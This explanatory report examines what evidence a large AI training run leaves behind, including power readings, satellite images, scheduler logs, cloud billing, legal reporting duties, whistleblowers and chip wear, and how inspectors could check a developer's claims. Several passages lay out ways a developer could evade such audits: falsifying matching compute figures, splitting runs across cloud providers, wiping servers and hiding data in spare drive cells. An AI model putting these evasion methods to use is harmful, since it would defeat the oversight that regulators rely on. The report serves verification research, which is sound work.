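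The method needs at least two readings per second, each averaged over half a second or less. At one reading per second the detection rate fell to 33 percent, and at one every two seconds the method did no better than chance. A billing meter averages over minutes, which erases the cycle, and no later analysis can recover it. Two readings per second for 78 days make about 13.5 million numbers, which fit in about 50 megabytes, so storage is not an obstacle, but someone has to decide before the run to record them.

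Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that inspectors install power meters and compare the total electricity used with the work a developer declares. The readings would be inspection records. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected that inspectors would struggle to tell what chips were doing from measurements such as power if a state was trying to deceive them. Kimpson and colleagues are more optimistic. The best disguise they found, varying the amount of work in each step, hid 73 percent of five-minute periods, but their method still caught 87 percent of runs over a full day. In a small-scale test, the disguise also increased the computation needed for the same result by 93 percent.

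Those results come from a model of a data centre, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real one. Other machinery with a regular cycle can cause false alarms, and the rhythm does not show how large the run is. Batteries could also smooth the demand before it reaches the meter. Operators have an innocent reason to install them, since large swings in demand can destabilise the grid. *EasyRider* turns a sudden drop in demand on the grid into a gradual change over tens of seconds. As smoothing becomes more common, records made outside the building will contain less of the rhythm, even where the operator has nothing to hide.

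### What grid operators record

Grid operators measure the power flowing through each substation. According to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), these readings arrive once a second, which is too slow for Kimpson and colleagues' method. Chaudhary and colleagues instead compare several substations. If one training job runs across several campuses, their demand should rise and fall together, so the software calculates the share of the total variation that follows a single common pattern. This share is about a third for three unrelated sites and 1 for three perfectly synchronised ones.

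The method is designed for live alarms, but an analyst could apply it to stored readings and perhaps show that several buildings had worked on one run. It separated synchronised from normal periods well on a simulated grid with three data centres. But it assumes that exchanges between chips last 10 to 30 seconds, whereas Kimpson and colleagues model a whole training step as lasting about one second. If steps are typically that short, readings taken once a second will miss much of the pattern.

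Faster instruments exist, mainly to help engineers investigate faults. In May 2026 NERC (2026), the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, called on grid companies to install fault recorders or similar instruments for large computing loads. The request is not binding, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). Fault recorders tend to save brief periods around a disturbance and overwrite the rest, so a training run that caused no disturbance might leave no record in them.

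A very large change in demand can be measured much farther away. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a transmission line caused many data centres in Northern Virginia to switch to backup power. Henry's *Large Load Risk* reports that the loss of about 3,000 megawatts of demand produced a rapid spike in the grid's frequency. All parts of an interconnected grid share nearly the same frequency, so an instrument hundreds of kilometres away can record such a spike. This is the closest electrical parallel to a seismic wave. But the Llama run's 25 megawatts are less than 1 percent of the demand lost in Virginia that day, and demand on a large grid changes by that much all the time. A bigger site could produce a clearer jump, but so could a power station or factory switching off.

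### Archived heat images

A satellite with an infrared camera can show which parts of a site are warm. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) published an image of a bitcoin-mining centre in Rockdale, Texas, in which each pixel covers 3.5 metres. SatVu says the heat of the chillers and transformers shows which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* adds that the satellite most likely took the image in 2023, which would mean that a record of the heat was still available about two years later. Such an image does not show what the chips were computing, because chips that mine bitcoin warm a roof just as chips that train a model do.

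An archive is useful only if a satellite was imaging the site at the time. SatVu's satellite failed in December 2023, and its successor reached orbit only on 30 March 2026. Meta probably trained Llama 3.1 405B during that gap. The American Landsat satellites have a free archive going back decades, but SatVu's *High resolution thermal data from space* gives their heat images a resolution of about 100 metres, so one pixel covers a hectare and can include both the chillers and the car park. The two current Landsats together pass over a given place every eight days, which gives about ten chances in a 78-day run, fewer if it is cloudy, and leaves the days between passes unobserved.

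### The building that remains

Ordinary satellite photographs are easier to find, and the building stays in place after the run. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that they are useful for following construction but not activity, because a finished data centre hardly changes on the outside. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites supply free images with 10-metre pixels. Identifying generators and cooling equipment requires a resolution of about 50 centimetres or better, and a recent image that sharp can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Older images are easier to obtain than new ones, which helps when investigating a run that has ended. In April 2025, the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates were complete, but images from that month showed that it had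 not finished the foundations.

Local governments hold building and air-quality permits, which can list backup generators and their capacity. Many American authorities publish these documents online, but authorities elsewhere may not. Builders may also depart from the plans recorded in a permit. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where the available permits had covered 15.

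Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate computing power from such material. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of similar products to work out how much heat the units can remove. From this they estimate the power available to the computing equipment. They divide that by the power each chip needs to get the number of chips, then multiply by the speed of each chip. If they don't know the chip type, they infer it from the owner's recent purchases.

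Epoch AI's cooling model gave between 77 and 118 percent of the comparison figure where one was available. This is a weak test, because the analysts had adjusted the model using the same figures. They expect 80 percent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and product specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. The analysts once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for the site's size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. For Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300 megawatts.

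Even an exact estimate of a site's computing power would describe only what the site could do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. At the speed Meta's chips sustained, the site could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days, or between 26 and 50 days if the estimate is off by a factor of 1.4. The estimate would be the same if the chips had never been switched on. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) calculates annual energy use by multiplying a site's capacity by the average share of it in use. Photographs of the building help to estimate the capacity but reveal almost nothing about the share in use.

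Electricity use, heat and satellite images also don't show whose work the chips were doing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists one owner, SpaceXAI, for the chips at xAI's second Memphis site, but three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor. An inspector would need contracts, invoices or the operator's logs to find out which of them used the chips in a given month.

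## Operating logs, invoices, legal documents and witnesses

A company that runs 16,384 chips for 78 days has to keep records so that engineers can find failed chips, researchers can see whether the model is still improving, and the finance department can pay the bills. Unlike electricity meter readings, these records can show whose job the chips were running and what day it began. But most of them are stored on the developer's own computers, where the developer can edit or delete them.

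### What a run leaves in the files

Developers rarely publish how long they keep such files, so the periods in this table are only what is common among technology companies.

| Record | What it shows about size and date | How long it usually lasts | Who else may hold a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler log | Chips assigned to each job, start and end times | Months to years | The cloud provider, if it runs the scheduler |
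| Failure log | Dated breakdowns, which rise with chip-hours | Weeks to months in full detail | Usually nobody |
| Experiment tracker | Error and tokens processed at each step | Years, unless someone deletes it | The tracking company, if it hosts the data |
| Checkpoints | The weights at dated stages | Days for most, years for a few | The storage provider, often encrypted |
| Code history | The model's design and settings | As long as the project | The company that hosts the code |
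| Cloud invoices | Chip-hours paid for in each period | Several years, for tax | The cloud provider and auditors |
| Chip purchase and repair records | The most chips available, and from when | Several years | Sellers, shippers, customs, the manufacturer |
| Staff messages | Plans, problems and launch dates | Weeks to indefinitely | The messaging company and the recipients |

The job scheduler is the program that assigns chips to jobs. Its log is the most direct record of a run's size, because the number of chips multiplied by the running time gives the chip-hours. Slurm, a widely used scheduler, keeps its job history indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit. An experiment tracker usually stores the number of tokens processed, which is the D in 6 × N × D, and the code gives N. Dates in the code history are weaker evidence, because Git, the usual tool for tracking changes, lets an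 author enter any date. If another company hosts the code, that company's record of when each change arrived is harder to alter.

Checkpoints would be excellent evidence if developers kept them all, but developers tend to delete old ones as new ones arrive because they take up so much storage. To resume training, a developer needs the weights and also two running averages that the usual training method maintains for each weight. At four bytes per number, a full checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B would take up nearly five terabytes.

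Failure logs can reveal the size of a run, though they are kept for other purposes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, mentions that a chip failed about every three hours during Llama 3's training, and that 100,000 chips would produce a failure about every 30 minutes. Both figures imply roughly one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the 30.84 million chip-hours of the Llama run would have included about 600 failures. The rate varies with the type and age of the chips, so failure counts give only a crude estimate of chip-hours. Still, if a developer reported a tenth of its true chip-hours, its logs would imply a failure rate ten times that of other developers, which it would have to explain.

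Developers create records well before a training run begins. Erben and colleagues estimate that they plan the infrastructure 3 to 12 months ahead, settle the model's design 1 to 3 months ahead, and run small experiments in the last weeks before the run to predict how the full model will behave. A developer that wiped the run's logs could easily overlook a purchase order or budget request from the previous year. Purchase records also limit what the developer can claim about dates, since it can't train on chips before they are delivered.

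Staff messages are less precise about quantities, but they can show what staff intended. In a copyright case that authors brought against Meta, filings unsealed in January 2025 quoted employees discussing the use of pirated books to train Llama models. The authors' lawyers got these messages because American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents. A foreign inspector would need a treaty to have that power.

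### Comparing the chips with the model

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report two estimates of a run's size, drawn from different records. The hardware estimate multiplies chip-hours by peak speed and utilisation. The model estimate is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The finance and operations departments hold most of the numbers for the hardware estimate, and the researchers hold those for the model estimate, so a regulator can check one estimate against the other.

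For Llama 3.1 405B, the chip-hours would amount to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips had run at peak speed. Meta reported a utilisation of 38 to 43 percent, depending on how it had arranged the chips, so the hardware estimate is 10 to 24 percent above the 3.8 × 10²⁵ estimated from the model. Part of the gap arises because the short rule omits the extra work of training on much longer passages, which Meta did for about 5 percent of the training. Erben and colleagues include that work and get 4.06 × 10²⁵.

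The comparison is much less precise if the developer keeps its utilisation secret. Utilisation is typically between 20 and 60 percent for large language models, so the same chip-hours could correspond to between 2.2 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even honest developers may differ in which computation they count. The chip-hours include every failed experiment and abandoned version that ran on the same machines, whereas Erben and colleagues would count only computation that contributed to the final model. They would also exclude the generation of artificial training text, although the EU AI Act's preamble includes it.

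For these reasons, the study treats a difference of up to a factor of two as normal. In a comparison of 23 models, the two estimates typically differed by a factor of about 1.4. The study suggests that a difference of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of a violation. If the difference were between a factor of two and a factor of ten, the regulator would have to ask for details.

A tenfold tolerance leaves a lot of room for cheating. Suppose Meta had wanted to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount of training compute above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and had claimed to have trained on 2 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. That one false number would have lowered the model estimate to 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a ninth of the hardware estimate and so within the tolerance. Erben and colleagues recommend using the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which lies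 closer to the smaller one. Here it would be about 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. A regulator could catch this by dividing the model estimate by the chips' theoretical maximum, because the resulting utilisation of 4 percent is lower than any competent developer would accept for 78 days.

A developer cheating more carefully would falsify both estimates. It could report 3.4 million chip-hours along with the 2 trillion tokens, and the figures would match. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot detect such fraud, and that direct verification would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware. The developer would still have to explain the other 27 million chip-hours. It could say that the chips had been answering users' requests, but then the scheduler log, network traffic and customer income should all reflect that.

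Erben and colleagues advise regulators to accept averages for the whole run, because individual logs from 100,000 chips would be unwieldy. That is sensible for routine reports, but averages are easier to fabricate than full logs, because fake logs for thousands of chips would have to record every crash and restart consistently. A regulator that accepts averages could require the developer to keep the full logs in case of a dispute.

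### Rebuilding a reactor's past from its logbooks

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with old reactors. A reactor produces plutonium roughly in proportion to the energy it has released, so to work out how much plutonium a country made, an inspector needs to know how hard its reactors ran and for how long. Nuclear archaeology is the attempt to reconstruct this afterwards. It usually relies on samples of the reactor's structure, in which years of radiation have changed the atoms. Reistad, Glaser and colleagues (2022), in *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology*, tested whether operating records could provide the same information.

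They chose JEEP II, a 2-megawatt research reactor near Oslo that ran from 1966 to 2018. Its operators wrote down every start and shutdown by hand, and noted the main readings at least once an hour. Machines also plotted readings on paper rolls, using around 700 metres of paper in a typical year. By 2010 some instruments were saving their readings digitally every 20 seconds, or 30,240 entries per channel per week.

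The team compared two sets of readings from a week in early 2010. The machines had recorded on paper the difference in temperature between the water entering and leaving the core, which is 6.15°C at full power. The digital files contained the electric current in radiation detectors around the reactor tank. Both showed the same six shutdowns on 6 February. Over the week, the reactor produced 66.9 percent of its maximum output, equal to 4.68 days at full power, or 9.36 megawatt-days. In a reactor suited to making plutonium, an analyst could add up the weekly output between two refuellings and calculate how much plutonium had formed in the fuel.

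The megawatt-days correspond to chip-hours, and the 66.9 percent corresponds to the share of time the chips were busy. The JEEP II records were convincing because separate instruments had measured heat and radiation, which are different physical quantities. A forger who wanted to remove a week of operation would have had to make matching changes to the paper rolls, the digital files and the handwritten logbooks. The spent fuel from all 52 years is still on the site, so an inspector could measure it to check the result.

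Paper records give forensic examiners further clues. The age of the paper is hard to determine, but the ink may contain a compound that manufacturers introduced only after the record's supposed date. Writing also leaves faint impressions on up to seven sheets underneath, and specialists can detect them decades later. The impressions can show the order in which someone wrote the pages, which would expose a logbook filled in all at once.

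Computer logs have no ink or impressions to examine. Reistad and colleagues published a hash of one of the digital files, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. Anyone can now use it to check that the file is the same one they saw in July 2021, but not whether someone had altered it before then. Likewise, an inspector who first sees a training log after the run learns little from its hash. If the developer had given an outsider a hash of the log every day, it could not have rewritten the log later undetected, though it could still have entered false data from the start.

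A mismatch between North Korea's declaration and physical evidence became a diplomatic crisis. The government told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's analysis of samples pointed to several separations. In 2008 North Korea handed over 18,000 pages of records to support a new declaration. Little is publicly known about what came of them. Reistad and colleagues expect that inspectors would go back to physical samples if serious doubts remained about whether documents were authentic. They also wonder why a cheating state would bother to forge records when it could say they were lost.

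That excuse is believable because organisations do throw such records away. No regulation set how long JEEP II had to keep its historical records, and a label on the shelf holding the paper rolls marked them for disposal after five years, though about 75 rolls survived. The team also needed an experienced operator's help to understand some entries. Training logs are likely to become hard to understand much faster, since developers constantly rewrite their software and engineers often change employers.

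The IAEA tries not to depend on any one set of records. It compares what a state reports with what its inspectors find and with outside information such as news reports and trade data (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Krawec suggests a confidential list of the chips, servers and network equipment in each data centre, similar to the nuclear inventories that states declare, but considers it unlikely in the near future because no international body has the power to demand one. Such a list would make it harder for a developer to understate its chip-hours by leaving a hall full of chips out of its records.

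### What cloud providers know

A developer that rents its chips leaves a second set of records with the cloud provider. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what cloud providers already collect. Providers know how many machines a customer reserved, of what type and for how long, because they have to allocate the machines and bill for them. To maintain their equipment, they also monitor electricity use, the traffic between machines, and the data going in and out. Some record how busy each chip is. They do not collect the customer's code or training data, which would breach the customer's privacy.

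Tens of thousands of chips, joined by a fast network and rented for months, are good evidence of a large training run but weaker evidence of its exact size. Erben and colleagues note that the rented capacity gives only an upper limit on how much computation the customer did, and that the provider's data is less useful as a check if the provider and developer belong to the same company. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on its own chips, so no outside cloud provider has a record of the run.

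A developer could also rent from several providers or under several names, so that no single bill looks suspicious. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank deposit into small sums to avoid a reporting requirement. The developer can run the pieces side by side, or one after another, passing on the half-trained weights each time. It can also disguise the training, for example by adding fake internet traffic to make it look like a chatbot service.

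Seferis and Fist's detection method measures the total arithmetic in each job, the arithmetic per second, and the speed of the network between the machines. It classes a job that exceeds set limits on all three measures as training, and a job that exceeds one or two as possible training. The software then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs and flags the customer if the total is too high. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ for a single job, so a run of 10²⁶ operations cut into ten equal pieces would still exceed the limit with each piece. Fake traffic would not hide a run either, because it can only add to the measurements.

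The limit on arithmetic per second is meant to catch anyone who could finish a frontier model in less than three or four years. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit equals the peak speed of only about 800 to 1,100 H100s. Far more companies rent a thousand chips than train frontier models, so the method would produce many false alarms. Seferis and Fist accept this because they think an unnecessary inspection is better than a missed run and because they expect few companies to be involved, but that expectation looks doubtful at this limit.

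Jobs that run at the same time on distant sites have to exchange data, which makes them easier to link. In ordinary training, each site would send an update about as large as the model after every step. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be 810 gigabytes about every six seconds, or nearly a million terabytes over 1.2 million steps. Researchers have developed methods that need about 500 times less communication, but each site would still send 810 gigabytes roughly every 47 minutes, or about 1,900 terabytes in total. This regular pattern would stand out in a provider's traffic records for as long as the provider keeps them.

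Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if developers could train the parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end. When they wrote, researchers had tested low-communication training only on models with up to a billion weights. Others have since used it to train larger models.

Splitting a run into consecutive pieces may be the more practical way to cheat. The developer has to move a checkpoint only once per piece, and a transfer of a few terabytes attracts no attention in a large data centre. Seferis and Fist's method catches this only if the providers know that the customers are the same party. It therefore depends on identity checks that can identify who is behind shell companies, and on providers sharing their reports with one another or a regulator, which they so far do only in part. A 2023 American executive order would have made cloud companies report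 foreign customers who trained highly capable models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Erben and colleagues add that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so European regulators would need other governments' help.

### Which records the law requires

The EU has the most detailed requirements. Under *Article 53* of the AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose AI models on the European market must write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the authorities on request. Under *Annex XI*, this documentation must include the number of parameters (N), the amount of training data (D), the computation used, the training time and the energy consumption. The regulator can therefore estimate the computation as 6 × N × D and compare it with the declared total. To estimate it from the hardware, the regulator would also need the number of chips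 and their utilisation. The annex does not name these, though it does require "other relevant details".

The energy figure may not be a third, independent check, because the annex allows a developer that does not know its energy consumption to base the figure on the computing resources it used. A developer that understated the computation could then understate the energy by the same proportion, and the two figures would still agree.

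The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to models, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless their model poses systemic risk. The rules also do not apply to models that a developer uses only for research before putting them on the market, so a model that never leaves the laboratory may have no documentation.

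Article 53 does not specify how long a developer must keep the documentation. The Act's ten-year rule, in Article 18, covers a different category, AI systems for high-risk uses, and does not apply until December 2027. Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market. The documentation is a summary, and neither the Act nor the code obliges developers to keep the scheduler logs that someone could check it against.

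California is so far the only US state with a frontier AI law in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, with its release date, languages and intended uses, and the largest companies must add summaries of their risk assessments. The law does not require them to state how much computation they used or when they trained the model. If they redact trade secrets from a published document, they must keep the full version for five years. An inspector with every required document could still be unable to tell whether a run used twice or twenty times the threshold amount of computation.

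California's law relies on companies to disclose their own risk practices and gives the state a role in checking them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents this approach as a way to gather evidence for later rules. New York and Illinois have followed. New York's governor signed the final version of that state's law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its most relevant provision, a compulsory independent audit, begins only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If the audit covers the size of the training run and the logs still exist, the auditor could compare them with the invoices.

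California may add something similar. Moses (2026) reports in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that in September 2026 Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on auditors working inside companies. Moses also expects the federal government to resist binding safety requirements, because the Justice Department has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's.

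### Employees who come forward

Staff can still remember a training run after the developer has deleted its logs. Meta's paper on Llama 3 names more than 500 contributors, and many other people at suppliers and data centres must have known that something large was under way. An employee could tell an inspector which logs exist, which ones someone has altered, and whether the company ran a job under a misleading name. This is especially useful when a developer has falsified its figures consistently. But people remember numbers poorly, and a disgruntled or mistaken employee may give a false account, so testimony helps most when it leads to a document that someone else can check.

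The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. The directive covers employees of both AI developers and cloud providers, and forbids retaliation against them. Erben and colleagues recommend secure channels for anonymous reports, and leave it to the authorities to decide whether AI developers' staff need more protection than the directive gives.

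California's protection is narrower. Developers may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that companies must offer an anonymous internal channel, update the employee on the investigation every month, and send summaries to their directors every quarter.

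Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a covered employee under the law is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who operate the chips and the accountants who pay for them know the most about the size of a run, but they may well fall outside that definition. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

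Such employees have some protection, since an older California law forbids retaliation against anyone who reports what they reasonably believe is illegal. An engineer who revealed only that a run was larger than the company admitted might struggle to rely on this law, because California does not require companies to report the size of a run. A treaty that limited training could close this gap by making false declarations illegal in each member state and protecting anyone who reported one. It would give less protection to someone working on a secret government project, because the employer and the prosecutor answer to the same government.

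## What chips and storage devices retain

If a developer has deleted its logs and no employee comes forward, an inspector can still examine the machines. Some of the traces they contain disappear when the power goes off. The traces that last as long as the chip reveal the least about what it computed.

### Working memory and drives

At the end of a training run, the chips' working memory contains the finished weights and everything else needed for another step. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used had 80 gigabytes each, or about 1.3 petabytes in total. This memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away unless the chip keeps renewing it. Without power, the contents fade within seconds or minutes at room temperature, or more slowly if the memory is chilled. The next job usually overwrites them sooner. According to NVIDIA, the software that lets the computer use the chip, called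 the driver, also scrubs the memory when it starts if error correction is on. An inspector would have to arrive before anyone restarted the machine or gave it other work.

Solid-state drives keep data without power, usually for months or years. When someone deletes a file, the computer normally marks the space as free, and the data stays until the drive erases or reuses that space. Drives also spread new data across their cells to even out the wear, so writing over a file doesn't necessarily destroy the old copy. Pieces of training text, temporary checkpoints or error messages may therefore survive by accident on drives inside the computing servers. The main checkpoints are more likely to be on a separate storage system. Meta's paper on Llama 3 describes one that holds 240 petabytes on 7,500 servers.

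Drives also record their own use. *Hyperscale-grade audit compliance*, a vendor's checklist for closing down data centres, lists power-on hours among the details the vendor's software collects from each drive. Many drives also count the total data written to them. Deleting files doesn't reset these counts, but any busy server would have similar ones.

### How hard it is to wipe a server

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how an inspector could confirm that a developer had erased everything on a machine. The engineers tested a Raspberry Pi (a small hobby computer), a server with NVIDIA's H200 chips and a 1-terabyte drive, and scaled up the results. They did not wipe a server rack, although others have taken the work to show that wiping one takes about 24 hours and leaves more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

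One method of checking that a machine has kept no old data is to fill all its memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that the inspector chooses. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations. A machine that had kept some old data would lack room for all the numbers and would have to recalculate the missing ones, so the inspector sets a time limit. The engineers who designed the method assume that a reply may take a millisecond. The processor they tested can perform about 40,900 steps of the calculation in that time, so they arrange the numbers to make recalculating any requested number take at least 65,536 steps.

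On the Raspberry Pi, the method overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive. Amodo Design estimates that overwriting the working memory in one tray of a GB200, a newer NVIDIA system, would take 43 minutes. Overwriting drives is much slower. The test drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 170 over the whole terabyte. The engineers used that rate to estimate that a system with 15 terabytes of storage would need about 25 hours. Writing to several drives at once might shorten that time.

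Amodo Design expects that some data, less than about one gigabyte, would be impossible to wipe, mainly because the machine needs some software to carry out the wipe. An outside reader tentatively calculated that the drives in a full rack have more than 100 terabytes of spare cells, which they keep in reserve and the computer cannot normally reach. A developer willing to reprogram the drives could hide data there.

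Less than 100 terabytes of evidence might remain after a training run, because the developer can destroy it. The developer can wipe thousands of servers at the same time and doesn't have to prove that it did so. If the drives encrypt their contents, it can make everything on them unreadable in moments by destroying the keys. The spare cells might still contain old fragments, but an inspector would need special tools to read them and would get nothing useful from an encrypted drive.

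### NVIDIA's error records

NVIDIA's data-centre chips record some of their own faults so that technicians can decide when to replace them. The board has a small permanent store, the InfoROM, for settings and health data. An inspector could match each board to purchase records by its unique serial number, which NVIDIA describes as unchangeable. The chips also provide several measures of past use.

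| Record | How long it lasts | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recent error counts | Until the driver next loads | Memory errors in the current session |
| Lifetime error counts | The chip's life | Memory errors since the chip was new |
| Repaired memory rows | The chip's life, with some exceptions | Memory that became unreliable |
| Driver timer | Adds up across sessions | Seconds with the driver loaded |
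| Energy counter | Until the driver next loads | Energy the chip has used |
| Power-smoothing wear | The life of the circuit | Use of a feature that evens out power demand |

An administrator can reset the recent error counts with a single command. On older chips the same command could clear the lifetime counts, but NVIDIA does not support this on Ampere and later chips, including the A100 and H100.

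Memory repairs are also hard to remove. When a row of an H100's memory becomes unreliable, the chip replaces it with a spare row at the next reset. According to NVIDIA (2023), the chip can make up to 512 of these repairs, and they last for its lifetime, although it can reassign a spare row from a minor fault to a serious one. NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics* explains that the InfoROM keeps an entry for each repair. The computer's log also records serious memory errors, sometimes with the number of the process that was running. This could link an error to a particular job, but the operator can delete the log.

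A single run would leave few marks on most chips. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta counted 72 unexpected stoppages caused by faults in the chips' main memory, about one for every 295,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the whole run would have had about 105 such stoppages across 16,384 chips. An inspector who read every board might conclude that the chips had been used heavily, but a single board would probably show nothing unusual. The worst-affected boards may be missing from the site, because operators can return them to the manufacturer.

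Factors other than use also affect error counts. NVIDIA notes that background radiation causes some errors in SRAM, the fast memory inside the processor. Software can also miscount errors. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes an H100 that appeared to have had more than 18 billion billion errors because the driver had miscalculated the count. An update fixed the problem.

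### Counts of hours and energy

The driver timer is a better measure of use than the error counts. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) defines it as the total number of seconds the chip has had its driver loaded. According to NVIDIA's *Change Log*, the company added a function for reading the timer to its monitoring library between versions 590 and 595. The timer on a chip used throughout a 78-day run would show at least 6.7 million seconds.

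The timer sets an upper limit on how much computation a chip can have done. At the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 6.7 million seconds allow at most 6.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need at least 15,000 chips with that reading. A chip that shows only a few hours can't have contributed much to any run. A high reading is weak evidence of heavy use, because the driver can stay loaded for months while the chip does nothing. The total also doesn't show when the driver was loaded, unless the inspector took an earlier reading.

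None of the main options in NVIDIA's management tool resets the timer, but someone able to rewrite the InfoROM might still be able to change the timer. The tool can check the InfoROM for corrupted data, but passing this check would not by itself prove that nobody had tampered with the data.

Energy use is a closer measure of the amount of work done, since an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) used the chips' built-in energy counters to monitor 208 H100s for four weeks, taking a reading every minute. A chip running at 700 watts for 78 days would add about 1,300 kilowatt-hours to its counter. But the counter resets to zero when the driver reloads, so an ordinary restart removes the evidence.

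Some newer chips have circuitry that smooths the swings in power demand that training causes. This circuitry wears out with use, and NVIDIA provides a reading of the percentage of its life remaining. Heavy wear would therefore be somewhat more specific evidence of training than a high error count. But an operator could leave the feature on during other work, or turn it off during training and use batteries instead.

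These records don't identify the model or the data, and a faulty memory row looks the same whether the chip was training a model or answering users' questions. If the operator has turned on the driver's accounting feature, the driver also keeps statistics on finished programs, including how long they ran. But new entries eventually overwrite old ones, and an administrator can clear the list with one command. An inspector could find out which weights a chip had processed only if the chip's firmware was designed to record them.

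### How transistors age

Transistors change physically with use. This is the closest thing a chip has to radioactive decay, because it happens whether or not the operator wants it or keeps a record, and an expert can use it to estimate how long the chip has run.

The effect is easiest to measure in SRAM. Each SRAM cell stores one bit in a pair of circuits that keep each other in one of two states, 0 or 1. When the power comes on, the circuit whose transistor switches on at the lower voltage usually determines the cell's starting value. In a new chip, tiny manufacturing differences determine which circuit that is, so about half the cells start as 1 and half as 0.

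Storing a value in a memory cell wears the transistors that are switched on, so they later need a slightly higher voltage to switch on. A cell that has stored a 0 for months therefore becomes more likely to hold a 1 when the chip is next powered on. Many programs store more 0s than 1s, so the share of cells that start as 1 tends to grow with use.

Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020), in *Silicon Dating*, used this to detect old chips that dealers sell as new. They ran five typical programs on Texas Instruments microcontrollers, simple processors for embedded devices, each with 512 bytes of SRAM. They heated the chips to 80°C and raised the voltage to age them about 280 times faster than normal, so that 156 hours represented five years. They used the measurements to simulate 1,000 new chips and 1,000 used ones, which guessing would classify correctly half the time. Their method classified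 84.1 percent correctly without information about which program had run, and 92.0 percent with it. For chips with about five months of use, the figures were 72.9 and 82.8 percent.

Chip ageing is a much less reliable clock than radioactive decay, because heat and voltage change the speed at which a transistor ages, while the half-life of xenon-133 is constant. More than 60 percent of the five-year change occurred in the first 4.6 months, which makes it harder to tell an old chip from a very old one. Some of the wear also reverses, and the test's accuracy fell by about 7 percent after the chips had spent six weeks without power. Williams and colleagues estimate that a chip needs at least a month of use before the test does better than chance.

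An operator could try to reverse the ageing by making the cells store the opposite values. For the chips in the experiment, undoing five years of use would take about a week per chip, provided the operator can control the voltage that reaches the memory. Another Texas Instruments microcontroller regulates that voltage itself, so the same treatment would take about 2.8 years, even at the chip's highest permitted temperature.

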